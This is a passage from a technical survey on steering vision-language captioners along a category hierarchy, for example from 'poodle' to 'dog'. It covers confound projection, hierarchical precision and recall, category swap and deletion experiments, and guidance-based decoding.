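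Classifier weights also depend on the units of the coordinates. In a simulation in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), multiplying the coordinate that carried the concept by 1,000 shrank the classifier's weight on it in proportion, so the weight vector became less aligned with the concept's direction. Rescaling the coordinates before training avoids this.

For categories in a hierarchy, the most relevant comparison again covers only text. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compared three ways to build vectors for parent categories in Llama 3.1 8B: averaging the children's activations, training a classifier, and learning a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's. Each edit was meant to replace one parent with another, such as "baseball player" with "soccer player" for Hank Aaron, and succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old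 one. For organisms, the success rates were 18% with averages, 28% with the classifier and 57% with the learned map. Averages did worst, but none of the edits changed the level of generality.

### Projecting out a known confound

If the researcher knows that the poodles were mostly indoors, there is a simple repair. Photographs of the same breeds indoors and outdoors give a direction for the scene, n = (0, 0, 0, 1). Projection removes the part of the child-minus-parent direction d that lies along n:

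d′ = d − ((d · n)/(n · n)) n

This turns (0, 0, 2, 1) into (0, 0, 2, 0). Subtracting the cleaned direction from the outdoor poodle gives (4, 3, 0, −1), which represents a dog in the same scene.

The repair works only for confounds that someone has identified and measured. If photographers also tended to stand closer to poodles, closeness would remain in the direction until someone built a vector for it. A confound's vector must also not include breed. If most of the indoor dogs were poodles, n might come out as (0, 0, 1, 1). The projection would then leave (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), and the edit would lower the breed coordinate only from 2 to 1.5.

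Erogullari and colleagues adjust the directions for many named concepts together, penalizing any pair that isn't at right angles. If the penalty is too strong, the directions become perpendicular but no longer match their concepts. In a taxonomy, the penalty would have to exempt pairs of parent and child categories, because a "poodle" vector at right angles to "dog" would have no component in the "dog" direction. Their method allows a different weight for each pair, so this exemption should be possible.

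Other methods search for confounds that nobody has named. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation with a similar negative one, which gives many steering vectors instead of one average. It then trains a sparse autoencoder to split these vectors into components, and steers with each component to see what it does. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) subtracts the features it identifies as noise and adds others that seem relevant. Both papers concern language models. To apply these methods to a taxonomy, someone would still have to decide what counts as noise. For example, a curly coat helps distinguish a poodle from other dogs, but "a curly-haired dog" would still be a correct caption after an upward edit.

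### A test of projection on category labels

Wu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Injection Without Distortion*, tested projection across levels of a taxonomy. Their method, GeCoin, edits the text embeddings of category labels for object detection, the task of finding and labeling things in a picture. They try to add detail to a label without distorting its general meaning. The method doesn't steer captions or move a label up or down.

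The detail comes from a language model, which lists the parents and children of a category. GeCoin puts these into sentences such as "a beagle, which is a dog, which is an animal" and averages the sentence embeddings into a vector k. Simply adding k to the label's embedding q can pull "animal" toward whichever animals the sentences mention. GeCoin therefore first removes the parts of k that lie along q or along the embeddings of its children:

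q″ = q + Pk, with P = VVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, which contains every direction at right angles to q and its children. For a category with no known children, only q needs protection, and the formula becomes P = I − qqᵀ/(q · q), where I is the identity matrix. Applying this P is the same operation as removing the indoor component from the poodle direction.

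Wu and colleagues tested GeCoin on iNatLoc, a collection of wildlife photographs labelled at six levels, from single species up to broad groups such as Chordata, which includes all vertebrates. The scores are average precision in per cent, from the version with the most training data.

| Label embedding | Coarsest level | Finest level |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.4 | 60.2 |
| Detail added without projection | 62.1 | 82.7 |
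| Detail added with projection | 67.5 | 85.0 |

At the finest level, almost all of the gain comes from the added detail. At the coarsest level, the same detail lowers the score without projection, but with projection the score is 3.1 points above the unedited one. Protecting only the label and not its children gave 65.4, so protecting the children helped too. With a smaller model and less training data, however, adding detail raised the coarsest score even without projection, from 31.6 to 33.5, and projection raised it further, to 41.9.

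Projection guarantees only that the inner product of the new embedding with the old one stays at q · q. The cosine between them still falls, because the added part makes the new embedding longer. If the added part is as long as q, the cosine is 0.71.

### Why moving down needs a choice

Removing the breed is enough to move "poodle" up to "dog". The researcher doesn't need to know which breed it is, because projection can remove all the breed directions at once, along with anything else that lies along them, such as coat colour. The starting category usually determines the target of an upward edit, although WordNet sometimes lists two parents. A downward edit needs additional information, because "dog" doesn't determine a breed.

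A parent category's vector can't supply a downward direction, because a "dog" vector, as Park and colleagues define it, raises every breed's score equally. Averaging the child-minus-parent directions doesn't give a general direction for "more specific" either, because they average to zero when the parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors.

A learned direction, if one exists, would probably work only within one kind of subject. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* trained child-to-parent maps on one domain, such as places, and tried them on another, such as organisms. The maps often still identified the right parent, but edits based on them worked much less well and almost never succeeded for some pairs of domains.

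One could use the image to choose which breed's direction to add, for example by taking the inner product of its activation with each breed's direction and adding the one that scores highest. The confound then affects the choice as well as the edit. With the uncleaned poodle direction (0, 0, 2, 1), the average poodle photograph scores 5 but the outdoor poodle scores only 3, so another breed's direction might score higher for the outdoor poodle. With the cleaned direction, both photographs score 4.

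One could also multiply the breed information already in the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. Doubling the breed coordinate of the outdoor poodle gives (4, 3, 4, −1), and the same operation would strengthen "corgi" in a picture of a corgi. If the model has failed to recognise the breed, the coordinate is zero and doubling it has no effect.

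## How can one tell whether an edit followed the hierarchy?

Suppose an edit is meant to change the caption "poodle" to "dog". Ordinary accuracy treats "dog" and "beagle" as equally wrong, because neither matches the label "poodle". A useful score has to distinguish a move to a more general category from a move to another breed. It also has to work on whole captions, which rarely consist of a single category name.

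### Scores that use the taxonomy

Hierarchical precision and recall compare sets of categories instead of single names. The researcher lists every category that the answer implies, which means the answer itself and all its ancestors, and does the same for the true label. If A is the answer's set and T is the label's set, then

precision = |A ∩ T| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|

where A ∩ T contains the categories in both sets and the vertical bars count members. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, compared these measures with several others on text classification. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, applied them to free-text answers about images.

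Two other common scores measure distance in the taxonomy. Tree-induced error is the number of links on the shortest path between the answer and the label. Lowest-common-ancestor error is the larger of the distances from the answer and from the label to the most specific category that includes both. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this definition in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models*.

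In a small example taxonomy, the path to the true label is animal, mammal, dog, poodle. "Beagle" is another child of "dog", and "cat" is another child of "mammal".

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Tree-induced error | Lowest-common-ancestor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Beagle | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.67 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

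"Dog" implies three categories (animal, mammal and dog). All three are true, so precision is 1, but the label implies four (animal, mammal, dog and poodle), so recall is 0.75. "Cat" also implies three categories, but one of them is false. Clean edits up or down the hierarchy therefore keep precision at 1, while sideways moves lower it. Upward edits lower recall, and downward edits, such as from "dog" to "poodle", raise it.

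The distance scores are a poor guide to upward edits. "Animal", which is true, has the same tree-induced error as "cat", which is false, and a larger lowest-common-ancestor error. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has the same drawback, with 0.57 for "cat" and only 0.40 for "animal". A steering study should therefore report precision and recall separately. On species photographs, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that LLaVA came last of eight models by exact match but had high precision and low recall. Its answers were often too general, but they were wrong less often than its rank suggests.

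A precision of 1 is easy to get, because an edit that turned every caption into "an animal" would achieve it on any photograph of an animal. The study therefore has to specify its target level in advance and count how often the output is at that level.

Average scores can hide errors in deep taxonomies. Moving up one level lowers recall by 0.25 in the example, but by only 0.07 on a path of 14 categories. On that longer path, replacing the label with a sibling still gives a precision of 0.93. Luo and colleagues' smaller model had an average precision of 0.85 on ImageNet, although it named the right class for only 41.5% of the pictures. The share of answers with a precision of exactly 1 would be more informative than the average.

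The sets must also include the category itself. "Poodle" and "beagle" have the same ancestors, so if the sets held only ancestors, replacing one with the other would score a perfect 1. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct check, sibling accuracy, which is the fraction of answers that share a parent with the true class. This includes exact answers, so subtracting ordinary accuracy gives the fraction that name a sibling instead.

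Checking downward edits requires finely labelled pictures. If a picture is labelled only "poodle", the answer "toy poodle" gets a precision of 0.8 whether or not the dog is a toy poodle.

### From a caption to a category

These scores need a category for each answer, but a captioner produces free text. Measuring how similar the text is to the label doesn't solve this. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested nine similarity measures on pairs of categories from two taxonomies, and none had a rank correlation above 0.35 with hierarchical precision.

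They mapped the text to a category instead. Their procedure first ranks all category names by CLIP similarity to the text and checks whether any of the top ten appears in it word for word. If none does, it looks for the other category names, and then for shared runs of four, three or two words. If there is still no match and the top candidates score about the same, it picks the most specific ancestor that enough of them share. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the highest score.

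On 416 hand-mapped answers, the procedure found the exact category 47.1% of the time, compared with 30.3% for CLIP similarity alone and 17.5% for a search for the exact name. Many of the errors were near misses, since the chosen categories had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.82 against the hand-mapped ones. Still, errors of this size could hide a one-level edit or falsely suggest one.

The procedure always returns a category, so a caption that no longer mentions the dog will still get one, perhaps "sofa". When several categories match, it picks the most specific, so "a dog with a poodle's haircut" may count as a poodle. These errors matter for steering in particular because an edit changes the wording, which may change how often the mapping fails. A researcher can check this by hand-mapping a sample of captions from before and after the edit.

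A language model can also grade the answer without a taxonomy. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* uses six grades: wrong, abstain, generic, less specific, specific and more specific. For example, "warbler" is less specific for a golden-winged warbler, and "dog" is generic for a samoyed. This handles synonyms well, but "wrong" covers both a sibling category and an unrelated object, so the grades can't identify a sideways move. The paper's correctness score also counts every answer not graded wrong as correct, including abstentions, so a captioner that always abstained after an edit would score 100%.

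### When the taxonomy is wrong

Synonyms can cause errors even when the mapping works. WordNet lists "pooch" as a child of "dog", so changing "poodle" to "pooch" looks like a move to a sibling and gets a precision of 0.75 in the small taxonomy above. But the caption is still true, and most readers would take "pooch" to mean "dog".

Categories with several parents are another source of error. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues needed a tree, so where Wikidata (a public database of linked facts) had several paths to a category, they kept the longest. If a researcher did this with WordNet and kept the path to "dog" through "canine", the caption "a domestic animal" would score lower on precision even though it is true. Counting the ancestors along every path as true fixes this. Several paths also make the distance between categories ambiguous, and Kosmopoulos and colleagues suggest using the shortest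 path.

Some entries in the hierarchies are wrong. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, corrected six taxonomies before building about a million multiple-choice questions from them. They used GPT-4o to find errors and Wikipedia to confirm them. WordNet listed the indigo bunting under "finch", but it belongs to the cardinal family. If edits are checked against the original entry, changing "indigo bunting" to "finch" counts as a correct generalization even though it makes the caption false, and the correct change to "cardinal" counts as an error.

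They also found "musical instrument" listed as a sibling of "instrument" under "device". A captioner that changed "musical instrument" to "instrument" would have correctly moved to a more general category, but its precision would fall as if it had moved sideways. They removed "tusker", a colloquial word for an elephant, because WordNet had placed it directly under "mammal", away from the other elephants.

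Correcting the taxonomy may not be enough for artifacts (manufactured objects). With the corrected taxonomies, GPT-4o chose the right label at the most specific level for about 86% of pictures, whether of animals or artifacts. It was right at every level for 68% of the animals but only 28% of the artifacts. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because WordNet's middle categories for artifacts are abstract and vague, and because the pictures often contain several objects. A low score for steering "armchair" toward "furniture" might therefore be weak evidence about the vector.

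The second reason, which applies to captions in general, is that a picture can have more than one reasonable top-level description. In one photograph from HierarCaps, a set of images with captions at several levels of detail, a man and a woman hold utensils near plates on a table, so both "persons" and "table" are reasonable. A steering study should choose one object per picture beforehand and score only what the caption says about that object.

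### Did anything else change?

The hierarchical scores do not measure leakage. If an edit turns "a white poodle on a red sofa" into "a black dog on a green sofa", precision is still 1, even though both colours changed. To catch this, a researcher can ask the same questions about the output before and after the edit, such as what colour the animal is, how many animals there are, what is in the background, and which other objects are present. A language model can answer from a caption's text alone, with "not stated" as a permitted answer, and a vision-language model can answer from a generated image.

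Contradictions and omissions need separate counts. "A black dog on a red sofa" contradicts the photograph, while "a dog on a sofa" omits details but stays true. Omissions suggest that the vector makes captions vaguer in general rather than acting specifically on the category. A short caption may not have mentioned the sofa even before steering, so direct questions to the steered captioner about the photograph are also useful.

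A captioner that samples its words at random can describe the same picture differently on two runs even without an edit, so this rate of change has to be subtracted from the rate measured with the edit. Changes that the edit should cause shouldn't count as leakage either. If an image generator moves from "poodle" to "dog", for example, its pictures should show fewer curly coats. A caption of a photograph can still call the dog's coat curly, because the edit doesn't change the photograph. Researchers who erase a category from an image generator must also decide which outputs should change.

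Scores also depend on the form of the questions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared multiple-choice questions about images with open questions that a language model graded. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL scored about 87% with answer options and 30% without, while the older LLaVA-1.5 went from 67% to 33%, which reversed the ranking of the two models. In a leakage test, four options would let the model guess the sofa's colour correctly a quarter of the time even after the edit had destroyed that information. Open questions avoid this, but their scores depend on the grader. A study could use both on a subset of its pictures.

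Leakage also grows with steering strength, so a weak edit can show little leakage simply because it has little effect. Category steering therefore needs comparisons at equal success rates, like those of de Senneville and colleagues.

### Controls

Even a clean upward edit might have little to do with the taxonomy. The first three controls below replace the child-minus-parent direction with another vector of equal length, and the last uses no vector.

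| Control | What it would mean if it worked as well |
|---|---|
| A random direction | Any disturbance of this size makes captions more general |
| A sibling's direction, such as corgi minus dog | The edit doesn't depend on the breed, and may only favour everyday words |
| A shuffled parent, such as poodle minus vehicle | The dog average contributes nothing |
| A prompt that asks for a more general description | The vector offers no practical advantage |

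The sibling direction is probably the most informative of the three vectors. In Shang and colleagues' measurements, siblings' directions point somewhat away from each other, so subtracting the corgi direction should push a poodle slightly further toward "poodle". If the caption changes to "dog" anyway, the shared effect must come from something other than the breed. For the random control, a researcher needs several vectors to see how much the results vary from one to the next.

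All of these comparisons need a limit on lost fluency. The perplexity limit from the work on ambiguous drawings is one option, but perplexity also depends on how common the words are. "Dog" is a more common word than "poodle", so replacing "poodle" with "dog" could lower perplexity and hide damage elsewhere in the sentence. A separate fluency rating would help. The researcher should also choose the steering strength on different pictures from the ones used for the final scores, because otherwise the vector has an advantage over the prompt.

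Prompting is a demanding control because a prompt alone can change how specific an answer is. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to "be specific" cut generic answers about flowers, food and pets from 39.4% to 22.4%, while wrong answers rose only from 15.4% to 16.8%. For cars and aircraft, generic answers fell from 74.5% to 45.6% and wrong ones rose from 8.1% to 11.0%. Prompts can also make answers more general. In what they describe as a toy example, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite a prompt over 30 rounds so that a model classifying birds would give a less specific answer when it was unsure.

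The most systematic comparison of prompts with vectors covers text-only models. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 72 targets in language style, personality and sentiment. Each target belongs to one of three levels. For example, a first-level target might be more redundancy, a second-level target an immediate paraphrase of each point, and a third-level target the literal string "(i.e.,". A language model rated from 0 to 4 how well each answer expressed the target, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is low if any of them is low. These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B across the three domains.

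| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The vectors did as well as the prompt at the broadest level, but at the finest level the difference of averages had almost no effect and the trained vector did much worse than the prompt. The other two models showed a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues also found that a stronger push usually expressed the target better up to a point, after which fluency and instruction following got worse.

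These levels describe behaviour rather than positions in a taxonomy. The finest level requires exact wording, but a caption target such as "animal" is also an exact word, even though its meaning is general. The results are a good reason to include a prompt in any steering study, but they don't show whether a vector would steer a caption to "animal" more easily than to "poodle".

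## What happens to captions when category directions are added or removed?

A category direction can make a captioner describe something that isn't in the picture, often while keeping part of the original scene in the caption. Most of the experiments replace one category with an unrelated one or delete a category. They show that these edits work, but give only indirect evidence about changing "poodle" to a more general category such as "dog".

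### Turning one ImageNet class into another

Rajaram and colleagues ran the broadest test of swaps, in LLaVA-Next 7B. They used random pairs of ImageNet classes (50 according to the main text, 200 according to an appendix). For each pair, they showed the model photographs of the first class, added the difference between the two class averages at every image token, and asked it nine questions. Some questions were direct, such as what the image shows, and others were indirect, such as how large the subject typically is or where one would find it. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for coherence and for how far it had moved toward the target class.

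Steering worked best in the early and middle layers, which adds some support to the finding that the model barely needs the image tokens after layer 12. The test behind that finding measured only coherence, so a fluent description of the wrong picture would also have counted as a success.

The scoring could not detect a move to a more general category. To check GPT-4o-mini's steering scores, human raters picked the class that best matched an answer from four options: the original class, the target and two unrelated classes. Their choices agreed well with the scores, but they had no option for a more general answer such as "an animal". Three of the nine questions also included the name of one or both classes, so a model might mention the target partly because it appeared in the question.

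All these edits are only loosely sideways, because two random ImageNet classes rarely share a close parent. The table gives paraphrases of four selected examples, each at three steering strengths.

| Target | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | A brown chicken on leaf-covered ground | A roast chicken on dried leaves or herbs | A thick-crust pizza on a wooden table |
| Backpack | Two lions against a white background | Two people in lion costumes | Two people with backpacks, in front of a white wall |
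| Groom | A black pot on a stove | A person's hands holding a pot on a stove | A man in a suit at a podium |
| Lemon | A basketball player on a court | A person in yellow holding a yellow object, possibly a lemon | A person in a bright yellow top |

Captions often keep parts of the original scene. Steering a photograph of hay bales toward "pizza" produced a caption about a picnic, which added food but kept the outdoor setting. The two lions became two people, and the white background stayed. Stronger steering preserves less of the scene, and the caption no longer mentions the kitchen by the time it mentions a man in a suit.

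The lemon example also shows leakage. At the strongest setting, the caption no longer mentions the fruit, but the person's clothes are now its colour. An average over photographs of lemons contains a lot of yellow, and here the colour affected the caption more than the category did.

In theory, a weak sideways push could move a caption up. Let c₁ and c₂ be the vectors of two siblings, p their parent's vector, and d₁ and d₂ the two child-minus-parent directions. The point halfway between the siblings is

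(c₁ + c₂)/2 = p + (d₁ + d₂)/2

A half-strength push from "poodle" toward "corgi" might produce "dog", because the part the breeds share stays intact while their differences from it partly cancel. Shang and colleagues measured an average cosine of about −0.30 between siblings' directions after whitening. If the directions also have equal length, the difference left at the halfway point is about 59% as long as either one. The examples above can't confirm this prediction, because a chicken and a pizza have no close parent. Their middle captions mostly describe concrete mixtures, such as people in lion costumes. The exception is the yellow object, whose captions mention a fruit or vegetable before a lemon or a grapefruit, but the general word there seems to come from uncertainty.

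### Edits confined to one object

Rajaram and colleagues steered every image token, so it isn't surprising that the scene sometimes changed too. De Senneville and colleagues steered only the tokens that cover one object. The way they built their directions may explain why vectors made from words failed in LLaVA-Next.

A language model scores the word "dog" with a vector that belongs to the end of the network, but the edit happens at the beginning. Their method, Decoder-as-a-Probe, translates the vector back. For a given question, such as what the object is, it approximates the language model by a matrix J that maps a change in the object's average image token to a change near the final layer. The researchers estimate J from derivatives on a few example images. If e is a small change to the image tokens, the score of the target word relative to the source word changes by about

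(w_target − w_source) · Je

where the two w's are the scoring vectors of the words. For a change of fixed length, this is largest along

δ = Jᵀ(w_target − w_source)

The direction therefore starts from words, but takes account of how the model processes an image.

The main experiment used Qwen3-VL-4B and photographs of labelled objects. An edit succeeded if the model's answer was the target word. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded when the steering vector had the same length as the object's average image token.

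| Source of the direction | Colour | Material | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, 256 images per class | 39.8 | 42.3 | 28.0 |
| Classifier weights, 256 images per class | 57.0 | 50.7 | 5.0 |
| Input word vectors, no images | 6.8 | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, 16 images per class | 83.5 | 82.2 | 43.8 |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the problem with word vectors is largely their coordinates. Object names were still much harder to change than colours or materials. De Senneville and colleagues attribute this to the large share of an image token that represents the object's identity. With the same method, success on names ranged from 17% to 48% across four other captioners. The targets in this test were also limited to only four common objects. On Qwen3-VL-4B, success was 20.7% for names not used to estimate J.

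These edits also replace one kind of object with another. Changing "poodle" to "dog" alters the object's identity less than changing "dog" to "car", so it may need weaker steering. When the question was in Chinese, the success rate fell to 11.7% for names but stayed at 83.0% for colours, so it is unclear whether a name edit changes how the model represents the object or mainly which English word it is likely to output.

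Edits that targeted an attribute usually left other attributes unchanged. At strengths where each method succeeded 40% of the time, answers about unrelated attributes flipped in 2.6% of cases with Decoder-as-a-Probe and in 6.3% with class averages. For category changes, there are only a few worked examples. In one, the researchers edited one of two cats asleep on a pink couch, and the model then described a cat and a dog asleep on a pink couch.

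In another example, a golden retriever beside a woman on a beach became a "large, light-colored wolf-like animal". The caption still mentioned the pale coat, the woman and the beach. Of these captions, this one comes closest to naming a more general category, because "animal" is true of a golden retriever. But "wolf-like" suggests a different kind of animal rather than a more general category, and "animal" may simply come from the question, which asked what animal was with the woman. These examples also show the technique under favorable conditions, because the researchers selected the image patches by hand and reported the smallest strength that changed the answer.

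An edit can also change the model's other inferences. When de Senneville and colleagues removed "blurry" from a moving taxi, the model's output described the taxi as stopped. When they made the taxi "parked" but left the blur, the output included a made-up reason for the blur. A category edit could have similar effects. If it changes a retriever to a wolf, the caption might also describe the woman as in danger, even if the vector contains nothing about danger.

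### Deleting a category from the caption

Removing a category direction seems closer to moving a caption to a more general category than swapping directions does, because removing what is specific to cats could leave "animal". *CFM* has the largest removal test, which covers every object category in COCO.

In the model used for this test, a sparse autoencoder describes each of an image's 196 patches as a mixture of about 12 named concepts from a dictionary of 8,192. The model rebuilds the patches from these concepts and passes them to Gemma-2-2B, which writes the caption. To suppress a category, the researchers turn off the relevant concepts before the captioning step. Google's Gemini chooses which concepts to turn off by searching the names of those active in the image. The baseline steers with CLIP, using only the category's name.

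The researchers used 80 pictures per category and counted only those whose original caption mentioned the object. The success rate is the share of these pictures whose new caption did not mention it.

| Category | Concepts turned off | CLIP baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 76.9% | 6.2% |
| Cat | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Fork | 24% | 61.9% |

Over all images, turning off concepts beat the baseline by only 5 percentage points, so the gains of 71 points for trains and 59 for cats can't be typical. For many other categories, the two methods must have performed similarly, or the baseline must have done better. The fork result shows that a direction based on a word can work for some categories, even though text-derived vectors failed in LLaVA-Next. This may be easier here because CLIP's training puts texts and images in one space.

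The test measured success by matching words and by using a language model as a judge. Word matching would count replacing "cat" with "kitten" as a successful removal of "cat", but the judge might not. In one example, turning off the "cake" concept leaves the drink in the caption, and turning off the "drink" concept leaves the cake. This is evidence against broad damage to the caption, but it doesn't show whether the cake became "dessert", became another food or disappeared.

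The outcome probably depends on which concepts Gemini selects. If it turns off "cat" but leaves the more general "animal" on, the rebuilt patches still contain the parent concept, and the edit has the form of a step up the hierarchy. If it turns off both, the captioner has no animal left to name. Mapping the same captions to WordNet and scoring their hierarchical precision and recall could show which happens, with little extra work.

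### A failed attempt to make captions more specific

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* includes something close to a downward edit, though for a different purpose. It studies drawings with two readings, such as the well-known one that can be seen as a young or an old woman. LLaVA-1.6-7B usually describes just "a woman" or "a person". "Woman" covers both readings, so the caption "an old woman" would be one step more specific.

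The steering vector for each reading is the average direction of 15 sparse-autoencoder features that respond to clear pictures of that reading. It is added to all the image patches near the end of the CLIP encoder. The table shows how many captions had the intended reading before steering and at the best steering strength that kept the text fluent.

| Pictures | Steered toward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
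| 12 duck–rabbit drawings | Rabbit | At most 1 | 4 |
| 10 scenes with a hidden face | Face | 3 | 6 |
| 10 scenes with a hidden face | Background | 5 | 5 |
| 7 young–old drawings | Young | 0 | 0 |
| 7 young–old drawings | Old | 0 | 0 |

Even the successful cases showed small effects. The weakest steering toward "rabbit" already produced two rabbit captions, and the strongest added only two more. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with random features, which matters with so few pictures.

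The sideways step from duck to rabbit worked on some drawings, but the step from "woman" to "young woman" or "old woman" never worked. Perplexity rose by at most 17%, which was within the fluency limit, so the limit does not explain the failure. The vector also changed the words about hair, so it did affect the text.

The paper concludes from two findings that the language model, rather than the image encoder, determines which reading is reported. First, features for "young" and features for "old" were both active in seven of the eight young–old drawings. Second, when a question offered the two readings as options, the model chose one for all ten pictures that it had otherwise described neutrally, four of which were young–old drawings, whereas no steering strength had this effect.

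A poor vector is another possible explanation. The features came mostly from generated portraits of young and old women, which may also differ in hair and clothing. If the vector consisted largely of those differences, the captions should change just as they did. The cause matters for a taxonomy because a better "toy poodle" vector in the image encoder might help if the vector was at fault, but won't help much if the language model's habits determine how specific the caption is.

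### Replacing the parent in a text-only model

For directions made specifically for a hierarchy, the nearest direct test involves no images. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* edits what a language model takes an item's parent to be, for example with the prompt "Paris is part of". The edit subtracts the vector for "part of France" and adds the one for "part of Germany":

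h′ = h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

Here h is the residual stream at the last token of the item's name, ‖h‖ is its length, and β sets the strength of the edit as a fraction of ‖h‖. The experiment applies the edit at every layer. Each level of the hierarchy has its own vectors, so the step from city to country uses different vectors from the step from country to region.

The items come from five hierarchies, and the experiment kept only those whose parent the model could already identify. It also tested the vectors on branches not used to build them, such as Asia and Africa after training on the other continents. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with the three kinds of vector.

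| Hierarchy | Average of children | Classifier | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 42% | 58% | 67% |
| Persons | 10% | 32% | 65% |
| Organizations | 7% | 35% | 57% |
| Organisms | 18% | 28% | 57% |
| Research topics | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The learned map did best in every hierarchy, but part of the gap may depend on the prompt. The table uses a multiple-choice format, and in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, switching to plain sentence completion raised the success rate of averages on persons from 24% to 52%, and that of the learned map from 67% to 82%. The criterion for success is also lenient, because the new parent only has to become more probable than the old one, not become the model's top answer. Even so, some edits failed. When the target for LeBron James was "tennis player", the model still answered "basketball player".

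Editing a model cannot always change the information that a researcher can read from it. On organisms that all four tested models knew, the vectors identified the right parent 75% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 80% in Qwen3 14B, but the edits succeeded 53% of the time in Llama and only 12% in Qwen. Category edits might therefore have little effect on a captioner built on a language model like Qwen3 14B, even if its activations separate the categories well.

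The experiments don't include an upward edit, which would replace "part of France" with "part of Western Europe". In plots of the vectors within a single branch, such as Africa, the main directions of variation often separated the levels, which is a hint that such an edit might be possible. But each level's vectors come from a separately learned map, so some of that separation could come from the maps rather than the model.

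### More specific captions without a category vector

An older technique changes how specific a caption is without any concept direction. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions*, adapted classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation. They fine-tuned a captioner so that it could predict the next word both with the picture and without it. When it writes a caption, it combines the two predictions:

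score(word) = p(word) × (p(word | image) / p(word))^γ

Both probabilities also depend on the words written so far, and the scores are rescaled to add up to 1. When the guidance scale γ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary caption. When γ is above 1, it favours words that are much more likely with the picture than without it, and these tend to be specific.

Suppose that, with the picture of a poodle, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "poodle" 0.3 and "labradoodle" 0.02. Without the picture, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0001. The table shows what share of the three words' total probability each word would have at different guidance scales.

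| γ | Dog | Poodle | Labradoodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 70% | 16% |
| 4 | Under 1% | 29% | 71% |

With a moderate guidance scale, the caption names the right breed. Guidance takes the breed from the picture, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one, as they would with a fixed vector for "toy poodle". If the scale is too high, the caption names a wrong breed such as "labradoodle", which is so rare that even weak evidence for it produces a large ratio. With a scale below 1, the caption uses the more general "dog", but the rest of it also depends less on the picture, and at γ = 0 it would ignore the picture. The main advantage of a good category direction would therefore be that it could change the breed without affecting the description of the sofa, which guidance can't do.

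At a guidance scale (γ) of 2, Kornblith and colleagues found that CLIP could pick out the right picture from the caption 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5% with ordinary decoding. But the captions' CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 126.1 to 78.6, and stronger guidance made the captions less grammatical. This is probably because a word such as "a" or "is" is about equally likely with and without the picture, so raising γ doesn't boost it, but does boost the nouns that compete with it for the next position.

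## Does a more general caption mean the model sees something more general?

An edit that changes a caption from "a poodle" to "a dog" could work in two ways. It could alter the visual information that the later layers read, so that it no longer indicates a poodle. Or it could leave that information intact and only make the language model output a broader name. The caption is the same either way, but the model should still be able to answer questions about the breed only if the visual information is intact.

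Even without steering, models often use a broad word for something they could name more precisely. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* sampled 64 answers per picture from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept the best one. On flowers, food and pets, the share of answers at least as specific as the label rose from 39.5% to 74.2%. Lucky guesses inflate the 74.2%, because picking the best answer requires the label. The paper also trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs, which avoids this problem. The trained model gave such answers for 69.0% of the flower, food and pet pictures, and wrong answers stayed at about 15%. Photographs of birds can't have taught it the names of flowers or cat breeds, so it must have known most of them already.

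### General names that no picture taught

A model can also use a general word correctly without any training that links the word to pictures. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) joined an image encoder to a language model, froze both, and trained only the projector, the small network between them. Their main encoder, DINOv2, had learned from pictures without captions or labels.

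The photographs came from THINGS, a database of pictures of single objects. Xu and colleagues used 17,336 images of 1,216 specific categories, which belong to 53 more general ones such as "bird", "animal" and "tool". They trained the projector on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" and kept a quarter of the images for testing.

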